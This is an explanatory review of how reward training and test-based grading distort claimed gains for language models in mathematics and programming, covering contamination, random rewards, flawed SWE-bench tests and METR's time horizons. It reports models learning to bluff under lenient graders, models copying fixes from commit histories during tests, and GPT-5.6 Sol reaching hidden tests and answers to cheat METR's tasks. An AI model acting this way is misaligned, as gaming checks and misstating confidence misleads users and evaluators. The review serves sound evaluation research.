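| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's solutions | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
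| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Abstentions fell sharply in every case. The families had different question sets, so their numbers can't be compared with each other. Within each Qwen family, the models attempted far more questions without becoming more accurate on the shared ones. The 14-billion-parameter model's calibration also got worse. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration error of 0.684 at 10% accuracy means its average confidence was about 78%.

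R1, by contrast, was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, so answer-based rewards don't always make a model more overconfident. Plain fine-tuning on R1's written solutions had much the same effect on abstentions as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of their loss. The fine-tuned models may have learned to abstain less from R1, but Tu and colleagues did not test this. They report modest accuracy on the newly attempted questions, so the extra attempts are useful only where a wrong answer does little harm. They also tested factual questions rather than mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ for mathematics.

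### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how such habits develop during training. In their main setting, a model can earn a reward b for a claim that the grader doesn't check, or a reward r for the opposite claim if it supplies evidence that the grader accepts. For example, the claim might be that a program is correct. One failing input proves that the program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none. If the program has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Answering "buggy" earns r only if the model also finds a failing input, which it does with probability p.

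If k of the n solutions in a GRPO group bluff and the rest attempt the honest answer, a bluff's expected advantage is

A_bluff = ((n − k)/n) × (b − p × r)

Training therefore favours the bluff when b is greater than p × r. If b is 0.5 and r is 1, for instance, honest attempts earn more reward on average if more than half of them succeed.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic puzzles, short programs and grade-school mathematics. No run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined for the puzzles and programs as giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. When the ratio started below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. In one set of puzzles, the model started with a success rate of 77% and a ratio of 0.95. It bluffed more at first, but practice raised its success rate to about 86%, which lifted the ratio above 1, and all four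 runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. In a control experiment, the grader rewarded a random 77% of honest attempts, whether or not they were valid. All four of those runs collapsed because a model that improved no longer earned more reward.

The collapsed models' internal activations still carried information about the truth. A simple classifier fitted to those activations before training could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart after training. Raising the reward for honesty also had limits. At a ratio of 3, two programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

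The mathematics experiment reversed the roles, because the safe option was "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. Adding λ to every reward changes no advantage, and turns the three rewards into 1 + λ, λ and 0. The ratio is then p(1 + λ)/λ, and it equals 1 when

λ = p/(1 − p)

This formula is Kalai and colleagues' penalty with the model's average success rate in place of the threshold t. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered, so its critical penalty was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both runs answering at most 3% of the test problems. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering in the only run, even though this was slightly above the critical penalty.

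With a penalty of 9, the model abstained on nearly every problem. The best strategy was to answer every problem it was more than 90% sure of, and a model that is right 70% of the time on grade-school mathematics probably has many of those. A scoring rule can therefore make well-judged abstention the best strategy without training the model to follow it. The experiments used small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, at most 200 training steps and often a single run per setting, so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger systems.

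### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

Instead of choosing one penalty, a developer can reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward

R = v − (c − v)²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is highest when c equals q. A model with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average if it says 30%, but loses 0.27 if it says 90%. Anyone using the model can then ignore answers below whatever confidence they need.

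A simpler method is to give a small reward for "I don't know." In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards of this kind significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But on any test that gives no credit for abstaining, a model trained this way could still rank below one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that separate tests for false statements would outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

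## How much of the reported gain in mathematics came from training

A typical paper on RLVR in 2025 reported that a new method had raised a model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 10, 20 or 30 points. A score that was too low before training, a lucky score after it, or test problems that the model had already seen can all add to such a gain, though readers tend to credit all of it to the reward.

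### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they rewarded solutions at random.

They also tried several other rewards, and the table gives the gain from each in points. The first column comes from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by co-author Nathan Lambert. The second comes from the version of the paper that Shao, Li and colleagues posted in June 2025.

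| What earned the reward | First release, May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers only | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Any answer in a box | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 15.8 | 21.4 |

The figures changed by 3 to 6 points between the two releases, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But random rewards produced a large gain in both.

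If every solution earns 1 with probability γ, whatever it contains, then J(π) = γ for every policy. Training can't increase this objective, yet the benchmark score rose. Shao, Li and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a safety device in GRPO. The algorithm uses each batch of solutions for several small updates, and for every token (a word or piece of a word) it tracks the ratio

ρ = new probability / old probability

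Once ρ rises above 1 + ε, the algorithm discards updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it. Below 1 − ε, it does the reverse. Random rewards raise and lower ρ equally often, so their effects cancel on average while ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Outside that range, only updates that move ρ back toward it remain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and corrections can go in either direction. If the old probability is 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, corrections to this token can only go upwards. Random rewards therefore make the model's most confident choices even more likely.

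Whether this helps depends on the model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as Python-like code, without running it, and these solutions are more often correct than its others. Training on spurious rewards raised their share from 65% to over 90%. Lambert adds that the team also trained without clipping, and that the results fit this explanation. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models, often gained nothing. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a training run with random rewards as a routine control.

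### Test problems in the pretraining text

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether the models could produce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of all the problems from the partial text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced the missing text for any of the LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

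In one case, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different question about divisors.

On this account, random rewards mostly teach the model the expected answer format, and clipping strengthens answers that it already remembers. To test the idea, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers in up to 20 steps. The correct answers are long decimals that a model almost never hits exactly, so a right-or-wrong reward would have been zero nearly every time. They used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer and b the correct one:

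r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

(The original adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 scores about 0.80 and 150 scores 0.25.

With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems kept out of training. Its average score passed the untrained model's, even when Wu and colleagues counted only the untrained model's best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

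Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Long decimal arithmetic is new to the model, but it also differs from competition problems in other ways, and a habit of writing code may help much less when nobody runs the code. The results on another benchmark, Minerva Math, are also hard to explain by contamination. In Wu and colleagues' own probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the Minerva Math problems from the first 60%. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which also favours the memory explanation, lists Minerva Math and MATH-500 as the benchmarks whose scores changed most under spurious rewards.

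A probe of this kind can miss indirect contamination. Lambert suggests that Qwen may have been trained on MATH problems with altered numbers, because it stays accurate when the numbers in the original problems are changed. Such training could help a model solve a test problem that it can't recite.

More recent work further complicates the memory explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an OLMo 2 model trained with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but gave random tokens in place of the problem, so the training contained no problems to remember. The model's held-out accuracy started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. However, the best run was picked by its test score, which depends on the correct answers, so 68.5% is the highest accuracy that random updates reached rather than their usual result.

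*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, treats the question as open. It adds the objection that the bias in the clipping account is too small to carry a signal. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5 came out.

### Starting scores that were too low

Part of the reported gain may reflect ability the models already had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers from 2025, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported much lower scores for the models before training than Qwen's own releases or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

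They list some likely causes, such as unsuitable sampling settings, limits on answer length, and scoring programs that miss correct answers in an unexpected format. The last can have a large effect. In one test from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 70% of the responses from a model that reasoned in Greek lacked the answer line that the scoring program looked for. Training the model on the format cut this to 26%. Wu and colleagues found another cause, Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in a set of markers. The template substantially lowers the base model's score, probably because the model never trained on it.

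In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, the model scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, about 70% after training with random rewards, and about 78% after training with correct ones. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. With that baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from about 21 points to 6, and the gain from correct rewards falls from about 29 points to 14.

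This subtraction is rough because it compares a trained model from one set-up with an untrained model from another, and the better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. The critique and the source of the 64.3% figure are not fully independent, because Ameya Prabhu is an author of both. Tu and colleagues, however, got a higher figure, 67.7%.

Measuring both models in one set-up is safer. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three other RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500. These scores were 12 to 15 points above the base model's, so a real improvement on this benchmark remained after the correction.

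The gains on newer problems were smaller. The same three models beat the starting model by 2 to 10 points on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 AIME the differences ranged from −1 to +2. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting. The 2025 contest may also have been harder, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that most models did substantially worse on it than on most earlier years' contests. The starting model averaged fewer than three correct answers out of 30, which makes small improvements hard to see. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general model Qwen2.5-7B, did improve clearly on the 2025 contest, from 0% to 15.7%.

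### Variation between runs

Language models choose tokens partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that a model's score varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and 13 on a 40-question contest. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two standard testing programs changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, while another model scored 26.6% with both.

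Many reported gains were smaller than this. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times, each with a different seed. An average over too few runs can still mislead, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that the averages of two sets of five runs on the 2025 AIME may differ.

Repeating the test doesn't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. The Greek-language study found that retraining one 35-billion-parameter model with a new seed changed its accuracy more than any change of data or method in the study. It estimates that a comparison would need about 11 training runs per method to detect the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Few RLVR studies have the budget for that many runs.

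### A comparison with and without controls

Tu and colleagues retested published models using the same family of prompts, the same answer-checking program and fixed versions of the test sets for every model. They averaged each model's accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

The reported gain can depend on how many attempts each model gets and how much it writes. Some papers count a trained model as successful if any of several attempts succeeds, but allow the starting model fewer attempts or only one. Turning on Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, in which it writes longer solutions, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 21.9% to 72.4% without any further training.

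The four trained models in the table all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from R1's solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024, as first reported | AIME 2024, controlled | AIME 2025, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 31.15 | 24.06 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | 24.79 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | 25.00 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | 30.52 |
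| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, version 1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | 33.85 |

Open-RS3's reported score of 46.70% corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 30, and its controlled score to about nine. The reported score is 15.6 points higher than the starting model's 31.15%. But when both models are tested under the same conditions, the trained model scores 0.2 points lower, a difference well within the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues had also found no significant improvement from this training.

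Luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Open-RS3's score had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so 46.70% is more than three standard deviations above the controlled average. Differences in prompts and settings probably contributed. Tu and colleagues don't separate these causes, and treat their table as evidence of how sensitive scores are to how they're measured.

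With controls, DeepScaleR still showed a gain of about 7 points on the 2024 contest and 6 on the 2025 one. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, from the chip company Nvidia, still showed gains of 14 and 10. Controls can also raise a score. Nemotron's rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on another contest.

Tu and colleagues also repeated the partial-prompt probe on newer models. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly and none of the 2025 AIME. The Qwen models were not consistently better than Llama at completing ordinary factual questions, so their success on MATH-500 doesn't seem to come from a general ability to complete questions. Tu and colleagues want researchers who claim a gain to run such a screen and include at least one test set that passes it. They also ask for results from at least three seeds and a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts for both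 models.

### Errors that come from the overlap

Contaminated tests, weak baselines, lucky runs and unequal numbers of attempts can distort comparisons in any experiment, even if the reward is unrelated to the score. In the random-reward experiment, accuracy rose even though the reward was unrelated to the score.

The overlap itself causes an error when a model learns the grader's format. If the same program looks for a boxed answer when assigning rewards and when computing the score, a model that learns to use the box raises both its reward and its score without solving any new problems. A reward for the box alone raised Qwen's accuracy by 14 to 20 points in the two releases, although clipping may account for some of that. Scoring the same solutions with a program that accepts other formats would show how much of the gain came from formatting. Correct answers with unsound reasoning also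 inflate both the reward and the score.

Overlap also makes the ordinary faults harder to notice. In a normal training run, the reward and the benchmark accuracy both measure how often a final answer matches a key, so when they rise together, they are not two independent pieces of evidence for improvement. Better formatting can raise both, and so can recalled answers if the pretraining text contained the training problems as well as the benchmark problems. With random rewards, the average reward stays at γ while the benchmark score climbs, so the score has clearly risen for some other reason.

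### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A gain that survives all these controls could still mean two different things. Training may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made the model succeed more often on problems that it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

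1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half of the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves easy problems 95% of the time and never solves hard ones. Its pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the trained model solves only half of them.

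Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this kind of crossover across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models at small k but worse at large k. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can add new ways of reasoning.

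One reply is that lucky guesses can raise scores when k is large. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so uniform random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. Tu and colleagues describe a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also valid, and say that it often shows larger gains from RLVR.

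Hochlehnert and colleagues also dispute that training narrows the range of a model's solutions, since they saw no consistent fall in pass@k up to k = 10. Their figures for the 2024 AIME still fit Yue and colleagues' account fairly well. DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10, which suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. For S1.1-7B, which learned from R1's solutions, the lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points, as one would expect if distillation added something new. But DeepScaleR still led by 2.2 points at k = 10 on the 2025 contest, and ten attempts are too few to show what happens at several hundred.

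Other results suggest that the limit depends on the training method. Tu and colleagues cite the work behind the Nemotron model, which used much longer training with periodic resets and reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach. In another study they cite, a model given extra reward for correct proofs it was unlikely to write then proved more theorems over many attempts. Lucky final answers are not a problem with formal proofs. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

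The experiments on both sides mostly used small open models and little computing power. Lambert guesses that OpenAI spent 1% to 3% of o1's total training compute on the stages after pretraining, and 10% to 30% of o3's. He expects reinforcement learning at that scale to teach new behaviour, as it did in Go. AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, so it had no existing skill to bring out.

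## Programming models rewarded and scored by tests

In mathematics, the grader usually compares a single final answer with a key, but a grader can run a program on many different inputs. Developers therefore grade programming models with tests, short pieces of code that run part of a program and compare the result with the expected one. Passing ten tests is better evidence that an answer is correct than matching one number, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and some tests require things that the task never mentioned.

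### How tests grade a change to a program

The usual format comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks are drawn from software projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue (a reported problem) that a developer had fixed. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader runs two sets of tests on the model's patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes and should keep passing, to catch patches that break something else. The model has no access to either set, and the patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

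The same format works for RLVR, with a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the pass rate, which is also the score a benchmark like SWE-bench reports. Developers are supposed to keep the benchmark's tasks out of training, so training and evaluation normally use the same kind of grader but different tests. A model that learns what such tests tend to miss can still get a higher reward in training and a higher score in evaluation.

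Tests can pass an incorrect patch. Suppose a function should return the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order, but doesn't sort the list first. For the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 instead of 2. The hidden tests check that the patched function returns 2 for this list and still returns 2 for 1, 2, 3. A patch that returns the mean passes both tests, since the mean of these numbers is also 2, but for 1, 2, 9 it would return 4 instead of 2.

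Now suppose the original developer put the sorting in a new function called `sort_values`, and the hidden tests call that function by name. A patch that sorts the numbers inside the median function is correct, but it fails because `sort_values` doesn't exist.

The earlier formula for a measured score assumed that the grader misses no real successes. If the tests reject a share m of correct solutions, the formula becomes

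s = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

where p is still the true success rate and f the share of failures that pass. With p = 60%, m = 10% and f = 15%, the score is 54% + 6% = 60%. The total is exactly right, although the tests misjudged 12% of the solutions. A model can raise s by writing correct code more often, but also by getting more wrong code past the tests, or by guessing the unstated details that they check.

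### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

In the original SWE-bench, some tests rejected correct fixes and many descriptions were too vague, which could make models look worse than they were. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result, a set of 500 problems meant to be more reliable. Scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models.

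The 500 problems cover a fairly narrow kind of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that about 90% are fixes an experienced engineer could make in under an hour. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

Scores rose quickly. Brand and Denain cite 33.2% for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the best score was 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. In April 2026, a co-creator of SWE-bench wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9% and that the benchmark was saturated.

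Any such score depends partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 23% with a different scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of R1 that scored 33% in Brand and Denain's set-up.

### What OpenAI's audit found

By February 2026 progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these problems (59.4%).

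In one problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. This name isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses another one fails. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer had fixed three issues at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

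These errors lower scores. They affect 82 of the 138 hard problems (59.4%), and those 82 make up 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the figure for the hard problems to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least 59.4% of its tests were flawed.

The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The audit is good evidence that some tests were too strict, but it can't show how many were too lenient. A test suite that accepts wrong code makes a problem look easy, so most such problems would fall outside a sample of problems that o3 often failed.

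Brand and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid and extrapolated from that sample. They meant 10% as an upper bound, but OpenAI's larger review found a higher share. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" without giving reasons, and still cites the 5–10% estimate.

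### Passing tests that should be impossible

If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% must therefore have passed at least 51 of them. Some of the required details may be guessable from the style of the surrounding code. A model may also reproduce them from its training data, since SWE-bench's problems and their fixes are public.

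OpenAI found signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1.

To check more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns of conversation. Each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's identifier alone. A failed probe doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a problem, as with the partial-prompt probes in mathematics.

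A test that checks for a name the task doesn't state lowers the score of a model that wasn't trained on the fix, but a model that has memorized the fix can pass. Such strict tests therefore lower scores overall and exaggerate the lead of the more contaminated model.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability, and stopped reporting them. This conclusion goes further than its evidence, because OpenAI gave striking examples but did not estimate how many points came from memorization. The Decoder also suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better.

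### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its repository, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

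The audit covers tasks that are too easy to pass as well as tasks that are too hard. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. The other common faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, all of which tend to lower scores.

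These counts make the best score look too high. A model that passed every sound task and every task whose tests check too little, but failed all the other broken tasks, would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed some tasks that a correct patch could easily fail.

Memorization may explain less of this than it did for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But a model can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of changes to the code.

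| Fault | Effect on the score | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details of the code | Lowers it | 49 of the 138 audited Verified problems |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | Lowers it | 26 of the same 138 |
| Tests check too little | Raises it | 4.1% to 9.4% of Pro tasks |
| The model saw the fix in training | Raises it | Some Verified problems, for every model probed |
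| The model finds the fix during the test | Raises it | Some models on Pro |

Better test environments can prevent the last of these. Epoch AI cuts off network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue. According to The Decoder, it has also warned that bugs in a test environment can let agents cheat or stop them from finishing a task.

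In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail: audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be the most useful of these for SWE-bench Verified, because a lead that exists only on the 82 flawed problems probably reflects memorization or lucky guesses.

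### Would a project accept the code?

A patch can pass well-designed tests and still be unfit for use. A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, and they also care whether others can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared whether a model's code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the model's patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

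Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four acceptable. Four patches are too few to establish how often passing patches are acceptable. Even if half of them were, a sample of four would include no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers.

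A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

To measure how consistent these judgements were, METR also submitted 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. By the adjusted rates, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

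Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were about as harsh on good AI patches as on human ones. If they recognised some of the old human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is too high and the adjusted rate for AI patches is slightly too low.

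Some rejected patches passed the tests even though they failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, and whether those count as false positives depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The test score overestimated how often the patches would be accepted by a project by 24 points, and overestimated how often they worked by less than that.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches, an error that was common in OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This result is compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that o3 often failed, and a sample of 27 is small enough that the true rate could be several times higher than one in 27.

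The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt at each problem, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR counted only the models that were the best of their time, this difference shrank to about 4 points and was not statistically significant.

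If the reward depends only on tests, a readable patch gets the same reward as an unreadable one that passes the same tests. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained this way may do better on work that a program can check than on work that it can't. In the maintainers' reviews, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Anthropic may have rewarded quality in some other way, or quality may have improved along with general skill.

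### The 50% time horizon

Pass rates are hard to compare between benchmarks because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model may take much less.

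METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six attempts at each. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, t/h is 1, so P is 1/2. If β = 1, the model solves tasks of length h/2 two thirds of the time and tasks of length 2h one third of the time.

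A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks and the grader. When METR (2026) moved to its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The grader can matter even more. METR also converted the maintainers' judgements into time horizons, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers.

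### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol got information about the hidden tests or found hidden material that revealed the expected answer.

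METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Runs in which METR detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A simplified example shows how the same runs can produce such different horizons. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves six properly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. With β = 1, the formula gives horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours. With a flatter curve, where β = 0.5, they become about 3, 16 and 87 hours. A moderate change in the success rate on long tasks can therefore change the horizon several-fold.

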